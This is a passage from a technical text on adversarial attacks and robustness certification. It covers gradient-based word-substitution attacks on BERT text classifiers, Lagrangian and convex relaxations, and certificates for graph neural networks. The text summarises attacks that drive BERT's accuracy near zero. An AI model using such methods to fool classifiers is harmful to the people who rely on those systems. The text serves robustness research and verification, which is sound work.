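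Guo and colleagues test GBDA on versions of the language model BERT trained to classify text. They attack 1,000 texts from each dataset and draw up to 100 discrete samples per text. Accuracy falls from 95.1% to 2.5% on the news articles of AG News, from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB film reviews, and from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp reviews. BERT-Attack, which swaps words by querying the model and uses no gradients, lowers accuracy on AG News to 10.6%. The two attacks have different access to the model, so this comparison does not isolate the value of relaxation. When Guo and colleagues optimise the probabilities on another model, GPT-2, and test samples from them on BERT using only BERT's predicted labels, accuracy on AG News falls to 8.8%.

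GBDA considers every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a text of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, this means 1.5 million variables, most of them for replacements that make no sense. Hou and colleagues instead use a language model to propose a short list of replacements for each position. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, their attack succeeds against a standard BERT classifier 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GBDA, and takes 3.65 seconds per text instead of 11.44. Against a classifier trained to resist word swaps, the success rates are closer, at 81.8% for their attack and 79.7% for GBDA. The two attacks differ in their candidate words and fluency penalties as well as their relaxations, so these results do not show which relaxation is better.

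## How does Lagrangian relaxation handle the budget?

A projected gradient attack stays within the budget by moving back to the allowed set after every step. In Lagrangian relaxation, the attacker may overspend but pays for it. Write $c(s) = \sum_i c_i s_i$ for the total cost of an attack, and choose a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, the price of one unit of budget. The Lagrangian is

$$L(s, \lambda) = F(s) - \lambda\,\big(c(s) - b\big).$$

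An attack loses $\lambda$ for every unit it spends over the budget and gains $\lambda$ for every unit it leaves unspent. The dual function is the highest value of the Lagrangian over all 0/1 vectors, whatever they cost:

$$D(\lambda) = \max_{s \in \{0,1\}^n} L(s, \lambda).$$

The maximisation over $s$ is the inner problem. The projection step used the same kind of multiplier, $\mu$. The right value of $\mu$ solved the projection problem exactly because that problem is convex, but for whole flips a multiplier usually gives only a bound.

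### Weak duality and the duality gap

Let $s$ be any attack within the budget. Then $c(s) - b$ is at most 0, so $-\lambda(c(s) - b)$ is at least 0, and

$$F(s) \;\le\; F(s) - \lambda\,\big(c(s) - b\big) \;\le\; D(\lambda).$$

The second inequality holds because $D(\lambda)$ is the maximum over all attacks. This result, called weak duality, holds for any $F$. Every $\lambda \ge 0$ therefore gives a dual bound, an upper limit on the value of every allowed attack. The dual problem is to find the lowest such bound, $\min_{\lambda \ge 0} D(\lambda)$. The duality gap is the difference between this minimum and the value of the best allowed attack.

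In the example with flips A, B and C and a budget of 8, the effects add up, so the attacker can decide on each flip separately:

$$D(\lambda) = 8\lambda + \max(0,\, 8 - 5\lambda) + \max(0,\, 7 - 4\lambda) + \max(0,\, 5 - 3\lambda).$$

The term $8\lambda$ is the price of the whole budget. Each flip adds to it only if the flip's value exceeds its price.

| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Flips that maximise the Lagrangian | Cost | Dual bound $D(\lambda)$ |
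|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | 12 | 20 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 12 | 16 |
| 1.6 | B, C, with or without A | 7 or 12 | 13.6 |
| 1.7 | B | 4 | 13.8 |
| 2 | none | 0 | 16 |

At $\lambda = 0$, exceeding the budget carries no penalty, so the bound is 20, the same as without the budget constraint. The lowest bound is 13.6, at $\lambda = 1.6$. The best allowed attack has a value of 13, so the duality gap is 0.6.

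At $\lambda = 1.6$, the penalty for the 5 units that A needs is 8, which equals A's value, so including A makes no difference. $\lambda$ is also the rate at which the bound grows with the budget. Raising the budget from 8 to 9 units raises the lowest dual bound by 1.6, to 15.2. The value of the best discrete attack rises by 2, to 15, because A and B now fit within the budget together.

### Updating the multiplier

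With a single budget, an attacker can find the best $\lambda$ by bisection, as in the projection step. Problems with many constraints have a multiplier for each, and the usual tool is then the subgradient method. If $\hat s$ maximises the Lagrangian at the current $\lambda$, the slope of $D$ there is $b - c(\hat s)$. At a kink, where several attacks tie, any of their slopes will do. The method takes a step of size $t$ against the slope:

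$$\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \max\big\{0,\; \lambda + t\,\big(c(\hat s) - b\big)\big\}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the attacker makes all three flips and exceeds the budget by 4 units. A step with $t = 0.1$ raises $\lambda$ to 1.4 and lowers the bound from 16 to 14.4. The attacker still makes all three flips, so the next step raises $\lambda$ to 1.8. Now no flip's gain exceeds its penalty, so the attacker makes none. This leaves 8 units of the budget unused, so the next step lowers $\lambda$ back to 1, and the cycle repeats.

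Shrinking the steps breaks the cycle. According to Fisher (2004), in *The Lagrangian Relaxation Method for Solving Integer Programming Problems*, a reprint of a survey from 1981, the bounds converge to the best one if the step sizes tend to 0 while their sum grows without limit. The most common rule in practice uses the value $F_{\text{best}}$ of the best known attack:

$$t = \theta\,\frac{D(\lambda) - F_{\text{best}}}{\big(c(\hat s) - b\big)^2}.$$

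The factor $\theta$ often starts at 2 and halves whenever the bound stops improving. With $\theta = 0.5$ and the greedy attack's value of 12, the first step from $\lambda = 1$ has $t = 0.125$ and leads to $\lambda = 1.5$ and a bound of 14. The attacker can stop at any time, since every bound along the way is valid.

### Recovering an attack

The best attack in the example, A with C, does not appear in the table. It uses the budget exactly, so its Lagrangian is 13 for every $\lambda$. Since $D(\lambda)$ is always at least 13.6, the attacker cannot find this attack directly with any choice of multiplier.

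For any allowed attack, the distance to the dual bound has two parts:

$$D(\lambda) - F(s) = \big[D(\lambda) - L(s, \lambda)\big] + \lambda\,\big(b - c(s)\big).$$

The bracket measures how far the attack falls short of maximising the Lagrangian, and the other term is the multiplier times the unspent budget. If both are 0, the attack is optimal and there is no duality gap. Larsson and Patriksson (2005), in *Global optimality conditions for discrete and nonconvex optimization*, study the case where there is a gap. At the best multiplier, the two terms for an optimal solution add up to exactly the gap, so a search for good solutions has to keep both small. In the example, A with C falls short by 0.6 and spends the whole budget. B with C maximises the Lagrangian but leaves one unit unspent, which makes its second term 1.6. An attacker who looked only at the Lagrangian would prefer B with C, which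 is the weaker attack.

If an attack maximises the Lagrangian for some $\lambda$, no attack with the same or lower cost has a higher value, since its Lagrangian would then be higher too. Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963) calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one. B with C is therefore the best attack for a budget of 7, and all three flips are the best for 12. No multiplier gives an attack with a cost between 7 and 12, so the guarantee does not cover budgets such as 8.

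An attacker can often repair a solution that slightly exceeds the budget, using what Fisher calls a Lagrangian heuristic. For example, flips A, B and C together exceed the budget by 4. Removing A leaves B and C, and removing B leaves A and C, a pair with a value of 13. The attack with A and C is optimal, because values are whole numbers and the dual bound shows that no attack within the budget can exceed 13.6. In 63 scheduling problems that Fisher reports, a greedy method found the optimum in 18, and a Lagrangian heuristic found it in 21 of the other 45.

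### Splitting a problem into easy parts

Lagrangian relaxation is useful when one constraint ties together parts that would otherwise be separate. Suppose the attack value is a sum over 20 nodes, each with 10 possible flips that affect only that node's term. With a shared budget, the attacker faces up to $2^{200}$ combinations, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. Lagrangian relaxation replaces the budget with a penalty of $\lambda$ per flip, so each node becomes a separate problem with 1,024 combinations. Checking all 20 nodes then takes 20,480 evaluations for each value of $\lambda$.

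Fisher dates the modern form of this approach to 1970, when Held and Karp applied it to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once. Their *The Traveling-Salesman Problem and Minimum Spanning Trees* uses a structure called a 1-tree, which is a tree plus one more city joined to it by two edges. A tour is a 1-tree in which every city has exactly two edges. The shortest 1-tree is easy to find, so the two-edge requirement makes the problem hard.

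Held and Karp give each city a weight and add it to the length of every edge at that city. Every tour uses two edges at each city, so all tours become longer by the same amount and the shortest tour stays the same, but the shortest 1-tree can change. Raising the weight of a city with too many edges makes the shortest 1-tree less likely to use edges there. Because this problem is a minimisation, subtracting twice the sum of the weights from the length of the shortest 1-tree gives a lower bound on the original length of every tour.

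### Comparing the bound with binary relaxation

In the three-flip example, the dual bound of 13.6 equals the optimum of the binary relaxation. Geoffrion's *Lagrangian Relaxation for Integer Programming*, a 1974 paper that gave the method its name, explains when the two agree. Let $X$ be the set of 0/1 vectors that satisfy the constraints the attacker keeps in the inner problem, and let $\operatorname{conv}(X)$ be its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of those vectors. If $F$ and the constraints are linear, then

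$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} D(\lambda) \;=\; \max\big\{F(s) : s \in \operatorname{conv}(X),\; c(s) \le b\big\}.$$

Binary relaxation maximises over every fractional vector that satisfies the constraints. That set contains everything on the right-hand side, so the Lagrangian bound is at least as tight. The two bounds are equal if allowing fractions in the inner problem never raises its maximum, which Geoffrion calls the integrality property. The three-flip example has this property because its inner problem only requires each flip to lie between 0 and 1, and a linear function over that range always has a maximum where every flip is 0 or 1.

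The choice of which constraint to price can therefore change the bound. Suppose A and C change the same node, and the attacker may make only one of them. The best allowed attack is then B with C, with a value of 12. Binary relaxation gives 13.5, from all of B and half each of A and C. Pricing the budget gives 13.5 as well, because the remaining rule, $s_A + s_C \le 1$, also has the integrality property. The attacker can instead keep the budget and charge a price $\nu$ for breaking the rule:

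$$D(\nu) = \nu + \max_{s \text{ within budget}} \big[8s_A + 7s_B + 5s_C - \nu\,(s_A + s_C)\big].$$

At $\nu = 1$, A with C and B with C both give 12, and no other subset within the budget gives more. The bound is now exact, but the inner problem is harder because the attacker has to search for the best combination of whole flips within the budget.

Fisher reports the same trade-off for assigning jobs to machines with limited capacity. One relaxation replaces the capacity limits with penalties in the objective, which leaves a trivial choice for each job. The other keeps the capacity limits and instead uses penalties to replace the rule that each job goes to exactly one machine. In 249 mostly small problems, the first relaxation gave bounds that averaged 69.1% of the optimum and never reached it. The second relaxation's bounds averaged 99.8% and reached the optimum in 96% of the problems, but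 took about 50% more computing time.

*Geoffrion's Theorem Beyond Finiteness and Rationality* (Dey, Meunier and Morán, 2025) shows that Geoffrion's theorem can fail for infinite sets. One example requires whole numbers $x$ and $y$ with $y = \sqrt{2}\,x$. Only $x = y = 0$ satisfies this exactly, but other pairs come arbitrarily close, and the Lagrangian gives no finite bound. Combinatorial attacks avoid this problem because they choose from a finite set.

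A similar result holds when attack values are not linear. The dual problem is to find the lowest number $w$ that is at least $L(s, \lambda)$ for every $s$ in $X$. This is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear, and its own dual assigns a probability to each complete attack. The best dual bound is therefore the highest expected value an attacker can get by choosing complete attacks at random and meeting the budget only on average. In the original three-flip example, this attacker makes flips B and C 80% of the time and all three flips 20% of the time. The expected cost is $0.8 \times 7 + 0.2 \times 12 = 8$ and the expected value is $0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 20 = 13.6$.

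Without linearity, the Lagrangian bound can be looser than the one from binary relaxation. Take the earlier pair of flips that only work together, with $F(s) = \max(0,\, s_1 + s_2 - 1)$, and suppose that each flip uses 1 unit and the budget is 1. No binary or fractional vector within the budget has any effect, so binary relaxation gives the correct bound of 0. The Lagrangian bound is 0.5, which is the expected value for an attacker who makes both flips half the time and neither otherwise, using 1 unit on average.

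### Certificates for graph classification

*Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2020) applies these ideas to a model that labels whole graphs, for example by predicting the class of an enzyme. The attacker adds and deletes edges, within a local budget for the changes at each node and a global budget for the total. The attack is written as minimising the margin, so the Lagrangian gives a lower bound on the minimum margin. If the bound is positive for every wrong class, it is a certificate, a proof that no attack within the budgets changes the prediction.

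Their method keeps both budgets in the inner problem and applies Lagrangian relaxation to a different constraint, the symmetry of the adjacency matrix. In an undirected graph, the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ appears in both row $i$ and row $j$, and the two entries must match, which links the rows. Without this constraint, the margin is a sum of one term per row, because the network has a single graph convolution layer followed by a weighted average over the nodes.

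The inner problem can then be solved exactly in two stages. First, for each node $i$ and each number of changes $k$ up to the local budget, the method computes $a_i(k)$, the lowest contribution node $i$ can make to the margin after exactly $k$ changes to its row. This contribution is a ratio because the network divides by the number of neighbours plus one. If the activation function is linear, fixing how many of the $k$ changes are deletions also fixes the denominator, and the best changes can then be found by sorting.

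The other stage divides the global budget among the nodes by dynamic programming. Let $M_i(j)$ be the lowest total contribution from the first $i$ nodes with $j$ changes. Then

$$M_i(j) = \min_{k}\; \big[M_{i-1}(j-k) + a_i(k)\big].$$

For example, suppose one change at node 1 lowers the margin by 3 and two changes there lower it by 4, while one change at node 2 lowers it by 1 and two lower it by 5. With a global budget of two, a greedy attacker first changes node 1. A second change at either node then lowers the margin by only 1 more, for a total of 4. The table also includes the option of making both changes at node 2, which lowers the margin by 5.

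Jin and colleagues restore some of the symmetry by adding $\Lambda_{ij}(A_{ij} - A_{ji})$ to the margin for each pair of nodes. These multipliers can be negative because the constraint is an equality. The added terms are linear in the entries, so they split by row and the same two-stage method solves the inner problem. If the solution has the edge in row $i$ but not in row $j$, the update raises $\Lambda_{ij}$, which increases what the entry in row $i$ adds to the objective and decreases what the one in row $j$ adds. The final solution may still be asymmetric and so may not describe a real graph, but its value is a valid bound.

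With ReLU activations, sorting no longer solves the problem for a single node, and checking every combination of changes quickly becomes slow. Jin and colleagues therefore also use a convex envelope, the highest convex function that lies on or below the original function. They first replace some ReLUs with straight-line bounds, then take the envelope of each node's contribution and minimise the sum of these envelopes over a set of fractional graphs. A local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so a gradient-based search gives a valid bound.

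To check how tight the certificates are, Jin and colleagues also search for attacks. Their attack alternates between a graph that meets the budgets and a symmetric one, and penalises the differences between them. On Enzymes, a dataset of 600 graphs with a median of 32 nodes, they can either certify or successfully attack almost every graph when the network is robustly trained and has linear activations. With ReLU, they can do neither for up to about 20% of the graphs. Certifying a graph takes an average of 0.37 seconds per class with linear activations and 1 second with ReLU. On DD, where the graphs have a median of 284 nodes, the times are 7.3 and 28 seconds.

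The certificates show only that a prediction is stable. On Enzymes, which has six classes, comparable networks classify only about 30% of the test graphs correctly, so many of the certified predictions are probably wrong.

### Bounds and attacks for neural networks

Jin and colleagues' inner problem splits into a separate problem for each node because each node's contribution depends only on its own row. In a deeper network, a single edge can affect the contributions of many nodes, so the flips still can't be chosen independently after relaxing the budget or symmetry constraints. Weak duality still holds, but computing $D(\lambda)$ can be as hard as finding the best attack.

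Gradient ascent on the Lagrangian over fractional flips may not give a bound, because it can stop at a local maximum. Suppose two flips each use 1 unit of a budget of 2, and together they lower the margin by 10, but either one alone does nothing. If the reduction in margin is $F(s) = 10\max(0,\, s_1 + s_2 - 1)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the gradient of the Lagrangian at $(0,\, 0)$ is −1 in both directions, because the first small fraction of a flip uses some of the budget without lowering the margin. A search that starts there stays there and returns a Lagrangian value of 2, while the true dual bound at $\lambda = 1$ is 10. For a classifier with a margin of 5, the value of 2 would suggest that no attack succeeds, yet making both flips brings the margin to −5.

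In *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) rule out projected gradients for verifying networks because it is unclear how far a local optimum is from the global one. Gradient ascent on a Lagrangian still yields an attack once the attacker has converted the result to whole flips and checked it against the budget.

An upper bound requires the global maximum of the inner problem or a number guaranteed to be at least as large. Such a number can be obtained by relaxing the network's own equations. The group's earlier *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) treats the value of each unit as a free variable within a known range. It adds any mismatch between that value and the one the previous layer would produce to the objective, weighted by a multiplier. The Lagrangian then separates into small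 problems, many of which are solved by setting a variable to its upper or lower limit. The input keeps its original constraints, and if these are a budget on flips that all count equally, that part can be solved with a sort. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid upper bound, and subgradient steps tighten it.

Better multipliers can improve this bound only up to a limit. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman et al., 2019) proves that the best bound from this kind of dual equals the best bound from replacing each layer with a convex relaxation. The dual may be easier to compute, but its bound is no tighter, as when Geoffrion's integrality property holds.

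Dvijotham and colleagues capture more of the interactions between units by writing $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ as $y^2 = yx$, $y \ge x$ and $y \ge 0$. Adding these constraints to the objective, weighted by multipliers, gives a quadratic Lagrangian, which may have several local maxima. They therefore allow only multipliers that make it concave, so that every local maximum is global. This restriction may loosen the bound but keeps it valid. The search over unit values can stop early, because a concave function lies on or below its tangent at every point. The tangent's highest value within the allowed ranges is easy to compute and is always an upper bound.

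A verifier can also combine an attack search with a separate bound, as *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) does for changes to a graph's edges. One component tests a particular graph within the budget. If the prediction changes, that graph is a successful attack; otherwise, the test returns "unknown". Another component computes upper and lower limits on each node's features over all the graphs that remain possible, and these limits can rule out an attack.

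## When does the relaxed problem have a discrete solution?

Allowing fractional flips raised the optimum of the three-flip example from 13 to 13.6, because the last unit of budget paid for a fifth of flip A. Suppose instead that every flip costs 1 and the budget is 2. The relaxed problem becomes

$$\max_{s}\; 8s_A + 7s_B + 5s_C \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_A + s_B + s_C \le 2, \qquad 0 \le s_A, s_B, s_C \le 1.$$

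The attacker makes flips A and B, for a value of 15. Fractional flips don't help here because moving a tenth of a flip from B to C gains 0.5 and loses 0.7. Since the relaxed solution is a discrete attack, it is also the best discrete attack, and the integrality gap is 0.

### Equal costs and whole-number budgets

The relaxed problem has a discrete optimal solution for any number of flips if their effects add up, each flip uses one unit of the budget $b$, and $b$ is a whole number. If a relaxed solution contains two fractional flips, the attacker can raise the one with the larger effect and lower the other by the same amount until one of them reaches 0 or 1. The total stays the same and the value does not fall. Repeating this leaves at most one fractional flip. If one remains, the total is not a whole number and is therefore below $b$, so the attacker has enough budget to complete that flip,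 or can drop it if it lowers the value.

With a budget of 2.5, the relaxed solution would add half of C and reach 17.5, while the best discrete attack would stay at 15. Rounding the budget down to 2 easily closes this gap, and an attacker who can only make whole flips loses nothing by it. Unequal costs are harder to fix. Giving up part of one flip then frees enough budget for a different fraction of another, and the budget can run out partway through a flip even when all the costs are whole numbers, as happened with A in the original example.

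Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, run into this when adding a feature or an edge to a graph has a different cost from removing one. Choosing the flips is then a knapsack problem, which means picking items of different values and weights under a weight limit. When there are only two distinct costs, they can solve it exactly using a table that tracks how many flips of each kind the attacker has made. For arbitrary costs the table may become too large, so they use the upper bound from the relaxed problem instead.

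### Flipping node features under two budgets

Zügner and Günnemann build their certificates for graph convolutional networks on the equal-cost case. Their attacker can flip at most $q$ binary features at each node (the local budget) and at most $b$ in total across the neighbourhood that influences the target node (the global budget). They compute a lower bound on the margin the attacker can reach against each wrong class, and certify the target node if every bound is positive.

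Write $x_{vd}$ for the original value of feature $d$ at node $v$, and $\tilde x_{vd}$ for its value after the attack. The original problem counts the entries that differ. The relaxed problem allows any $\tilde x_{vd}$ between 0 and 1 and adds up the sizes of the changes:

$$\sum_{v,d} |\tilde x_{vd} - x_{vd}| \le b, \qquad \sum_{d} |\tilde x_{vd} - x_{vd}| \le q \;\text{ for every node } v.$$

For 0/1 features these sums are the numbers of flips, so the relaxed set contains every allowed attack.

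The exchange argument still works with the extra local budgets. The attacker first trades fractions within each node until at most one fractional flip remains there. A node with one fractional flip has a non-integer total, so it has local budget to spare, and the attacker can then trade fractions between nodes. This leaves at most one fractional flip in the graph, which the attacker can complete or drop as before.

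The argument relies on each feature belonging to one node. An undirected edge counts towards the local budgets of both its endpoints, and a fractional attack can then have a larger total effect than any discrete attack. For example, suppose there are three possible edges between three nodes, each edge has an effect of 1, and each node has a local budget of 1. Any two of the edges share a node, so a discrete attack can add only one edge, for a total effect of 1. A fractional attack can add half of each edge, for a total effect of 1.5.

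### The ReLU envelope

In a neural network, the effects of feature flips add up only as far as the first ReLU. To get past it, Zügner and Günnemann use a relaxation from Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Let $z$ be the input to a ReLU and $h = \max(0, z)$ its output, and suppose that $z$ stays between $R$ and $S$ under every allowed attack. If $R$ and $S$ are both positive, the ReLU just passes its input on, and if both are negative, it always outputs 0. Only when $R < 0 < S$ does anything need relaxing. The method then lets $h$ take any value that satisfies

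$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{S\,(z - R)}{S - R}.$$

These inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between $R$ and $S$. If $z$ ranges from −1 to 3, for example, the ReLU maps an input of 0 to 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75. A wide range makes a large triangle and a loose bound, so the method needs values of $R$ and $S$ close to the true limits of $z$. In the first hidden layer, $z$ is a linear function of the features, so choosing the flips with the largest effects on $z$, within both budgets, gives the exact limits. For later layers, Zügner and Günnemann use interval arithmetic, which combines the limits from the previous layer and is less precise.

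The constraints and the margin are now all linear. The minimum margin of this linear program is at most the true minimum, so a positive value certifies robustness. General-purpose solvers would be slow on a program with a variable for every hidden unit, so Zügner and Günnemann use its dual. By weak duality, any feasible choice of dual variables gives a lower bound on the minimum margin.

The dual amounts to replacing each undecided ReLU with a straight line. Where a larger output would lower the margin, the bound uses the top edge of the triangle. Where a larger output would raise the margin, it uses the line $h \ge \alpha z$, and any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 will do. Substituting these lines from the last layer back to the first takes about as much work as an ordinary backward pass. It leaves a bound that is linear in the flips:

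$$\text{margin}(s) \;\ge\; m - \sum_{v,d} \Delta_{vd}\, s_{vd}.$$

Here $m$ is the bound with no flips, and $\Delta_{vd}$ is the amount by which flipping feature $d$ at node $v$ lowers it, or 0 if the flip would raise it. Finding the worst case is now the easy problem with equal costs. The method keeps the $q$ largest values of $\Delta_{vd}$ at each node and takes the $b$ largest of those.

In the dual, this step appears as a choice of multipliers, with $\lambda$ for the global budget and $\lambda_v$ for the local budget at node $v$. The largest total effect within both budgets equals

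$$\min_{\lambda,\, \lambda_v \ge 0} \Big[\, b\lambda + q\sum_v \lambda_v + \sum_{v,d} \max(0,\; \Delta_{vd} - \lambda - \lambda_v) \Big].$$

Finding optimal multipliers requires no search. An optimal $\lambda$ is the $b$-th largest of the effects that the method kept, and $\lambda_v$ is the amount by which the $q$-th largest effect at node $v$ exceeds $\lambda$, or 0 if it does not. Suppose node 1 has flips with effects 6, 5 and 4, node 2 has flips with effects 3 and 1, and the budgets are $q = 2$ and $b = 3$. The worst attack uses the flips with effects 6, 5 and 3, for a total of 14. The multipliers are $\lambda = 3$, $\lambda_1 = 2$ and $\lambda_2 = 0$, so $\lambda + \lambda_v$ is 5 at node 1 and 3 at node 2. Only the flip with effect 6 exceeds the sum at its node, by 1, and the expression in brackets is also $9 + 4 + 1 = 14$.

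If $m$ is 15 in this example, the margin stays at 1 or more and the node is certifiably robust. If $m$ is 13, the bound drops to −1 and is inconclusive, but the three flips are still an allowed attack. Zügner and Günnemann run the original network with these flips applied. If the resulting margin is negative, the node is not robust. Otherwise, we don't know whether it is robust.

Schuchardt and colleagues extend this method to flips that use different amounts of the budget by multiplying $\lambda + \lambda_v$ by the amount each flip uses. The certificates remain valid, but the worst case may then include a fractional flip.

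### Where the slack comes from

Once the slopes are fixed, allowing fractional flips doesn't change the minimum of the linear bound, because whole flips attain it. Any remaining slack comes from replacing the ReLUs with straight lines.

Zügner and Günnemann go further and state that the full linear program always has an optimal solution with whole flips. That is not true in general. Take a single node with one binary feature $x$, and suppose the margin is

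$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x).$$

The margin is ½ at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but 0 at $x = ½$, so the relaxed minimum is 0 and only a fractional value of $x$ attains it. The published proof fixes the slopes at their best values and then finds the best flips for those slopes. In this example the best slopes are equal, so the two lines cancel and the linear bound is 0 for every $x$. Leaving the feature at 0 attains that bound, but the relaxed network's margin there is ½. The error in the proof does not invalidate any certificates, since a relaxed minimum that is too low can only prevent the method from issuing one.

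In practice, the choice of slopes matters little for these networks. By default, Zügner and Günnemann use Wong and Kolter's choice, $\alpha = S/(S-R)$, instead of optimising the slopes. This lowers the largest budget at which they can certify a node by an average of 0.54 flips on Cora-ML, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed. When they do optimise the slopes, the bound matches the value of the attack built from it for most nodes.

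Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, set the slope of the lower line to 1 if $S \ge |R|$ and to 0 otherwise. Among slopes from 0 to 1, this choice gives the smallest area between the lower line and the top edge of the triangle, because the area changes linearly with the slope and so is smallest at an endpoint. Their bound is again linear in the flips, and they minimise it by taking the largest effects within the two budgets. They report tighter bounds and shorter running times than earlier methods.

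An example from Chen and colleagues shows why it helps to keep the bounds as functions of the flips. A network gives a node scores of 2.5 and 1.5 for two classes, and the attacker has one flip. Interval arithmetic bounds each score separately, the first between 1.5 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2. These ranges overlap, so it cannot certify the node. But both scores contain the same term, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The linear bounds keep this shared term and show that the difference is always at least 0.5.

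### How many nodes the certificates cover

Zügner and Günnemann test networks with one hidden layer of 32 units on three citation networks, with a global budget of 12 flips. They compare standard training with robust training, which penalises the network whenever the certified lower bound on a node's margin falls below a threshold. The threshold is about 2.2 for nodes with known labels and 0.4 for the rest, where the network's own prediction may be wrong.

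| Dataset | Certified robust, standard training (%) | Certified non-robust, standard training (%) | Certified robust, robust training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 54 | about 25 | 91 |
| Citeseer | 17 | about 67 | 76 |
| PubMed | 15 | at least 55 | 63 |

The PubMed figure for non-robust nodes follows from another of their results, that with standard training at most 30% of nodes remain undecided at any budget on any of the datasets. The local budget is 1% of the number of features, which is about 29 flips on Cora-ML, 37 on Citeseer and 5 on PubMed. When the total budget is 12 flips, the local budget therefore restricts the attacker only on PubMed.

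On Citeseer, about two thirds of the nodes had a successful attack before robust training, and at most 24% can have one afterwards. The certified share therefore rose at least partly because the network became more robust, though training against a bound may also have made it easier to analyse. On Cora-ML, the share of nodes with a successful attack falls from about a quarter to at most 9%. On PubMed, at most 37% of the nodes can have a successful attack after robust training. Accuracy on the nodes without labels hardly changes, staying at 83% on Cora-ML and 86% on PubMed and rising from 67% to 68% on Citeseer.

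### Rounding one entry at a time

When flips interact, the best fractional point may be hard to find, so it is useful to know when any fractional point can be converted to a discrete attack that is at least as good. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give a condition for this in *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation*. They minimise a loss $\ell(s)$ over fractional vectors, then round the entries one at a time, in any order. They set each entry to 0 or 1, whichever gives the lower loss with all the others held fixed.

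The condition is that $\ell$ is concave in each entry separately: when only one entry varies, the graph of $\ell$ never lies below the straight line between its endpoints. The proof takes one line. For any entry $i$,

$$\ell(\dots, s_i, \dots) \;\ge\; (1 - s_i)\,\ell(\dots, 0, \dots) + s_i\,\ell(\dots, 1, \dots) \;\ge\; \min\{\ell(\dots, 0, \dots),\; \ell(\dots, 1, \dots)\}.$$

The first inequality follows from concavity, and the second holds because a weighted average of two values is at least the smaller one. So no step raises the loss, and after $n$ steps every entry is 0 or 1. For an attacker who maximises, the inequalities reverse, and the attack value must be convex in each entry.

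This is a weaker requirement than ordinary concavity. The product $s_1 s_2$ meets it because it is linear in each entry when the other is fixed, although it is not jointly concave. The starting point doesn't have to be optimal, so the result also applies to a gradient search that stops at a local minimum.

### Enforcing the budget with a penalty

Rounding entries one at a time can break the budget, because each step considers only the loss. Wang and colleagues therefore build the constraint into the loss as a penalty:

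$$\ell(s) = f(s) + \beta\, g(s).$$

Here $f$ is the cost to minimise and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The function $g$ is never negative, and on discrete vectors it is below 1 for allowed solutions and at least 1 for all others. Both relaxed functions must be concave in each entry and match the original functions on discrete vectors. The cost $f$ must not be negative, and $\beta$ must exceed the cost of every allowed solution. If the fractional solution has a loss below $\beta$, rounding produces an allowed solution whose cost is no higher than that loss. This is because rounding keeps the loss below $\beta$, while a solution that broke the constraint would incur a penalty of at least $\beta$.

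In the original three-flip example, with costs of 5, 4 and 3 and a budget of 8, an attack exceeds the budget exactly when it includes both A and B. The penalty can therefore be $g(s) = s_A s_B$. Taking $f$ as 20 minus the attack value keeps it from going negative, and $\beta = 21$ is large enough:

$$\ell(s) = 20 - 8s_A - 7s_B - 5s_C + 21\,s_A s_B.$$

At the relaxed optimum $(0.2,\, 1,\, 1)$, the loss is 10.6. Rounding A up to 1 would raise the loss to 21, while rounding it down to 0 lowers the loss to 8, so the result is B with C, which has an attack value of 12. Rounding from $(0.9,\, 0.1,\, 1)$, where the loss is 8.99, gives A with C, which has the optimal value of 13. The theorem guarantees a discrete attack whose penalised loss is no higher than the starting point's, but it doesn't guarantee the best attack.

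The usual penalty for exceeding the budget, $\max(0,\, c(s) - b)$, is convex and does not meet the concavity condition. For example, suppose a single flip has an attack value of 4 and a cost of 2, the budget is 1, and $f(s) = 4 - 4s$. Half the flip uses the whole budget without a penalty and gives a loss of 2. Rounding down to no flip raises the loss to 4. Rounding up to a full flip reduces $f$ to 0 but adds a penalty of $\beta$, which has to be larger than 4, so the loss rises in both cases. The Lagrangian's penalty, $\lambda(c(s) - b)$, is linear and therefore meets the condition, but it does not stop the rounded attack from exceeding the budget.

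### Expected values under independent flips

Every function on discrete attacks has at least one relaxation that meets the concavity condition, namely $\bar F(s)$, its expected value under independent flips. Separating the cases where flip $i$ does and does not happen gives

$$\bar F(s) = (1 - s_i)\,\bar F(\dots, 0, \dots) + s_i\,\bar F(\dots, 1, \dots),$$

so $\bar F$ is linear in each entry. Rounding then means fixing one flip at a time to whichever choice has the better expected result. For the two flips that only work together, starting from $(0.5,\, 0.5)$, making the first flip raises the expected value from 0.25 to 0.5, and making the second raises it to 1. The penalty $s_A s_B$ is also an expected value of this kind: it is the probability that independent flips exceed the budget.

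Wang and colleagues point out that an earlier method by Karalias and Loukas rounds by comparing expected values in this way, and is practical only when the loss has a special structure that makes those values quick to compute. The entrywise condition also allows relaxations that don't equal an expected value between the discrete points.

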